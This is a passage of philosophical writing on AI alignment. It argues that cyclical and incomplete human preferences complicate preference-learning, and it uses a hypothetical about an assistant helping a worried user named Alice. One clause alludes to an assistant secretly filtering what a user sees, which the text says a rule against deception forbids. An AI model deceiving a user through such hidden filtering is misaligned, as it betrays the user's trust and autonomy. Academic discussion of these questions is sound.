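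A different reply is that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which a helper shouldn't copy. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a system that imitated people's cyclical preferences would reproduce their oversights instead of serving their interests, and favours methods that rule out such cycles from the start. This is a good reason not to imitate every choice, but it doesn't answer the point about incomplete preferences, because the woman who can't rank the two countries hasn't contradicted herself.

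Much of the original problem remains because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system guided by the ideal of a good assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. Suppose Alice says, "I can't stop worrying about my sister." A rule against deception forbids the secret filter, but Alice might want the latest test results, something to help her sleep, or a lift to the hospital. The assistant would have to ask her, or know her well enough to tell which she wants.
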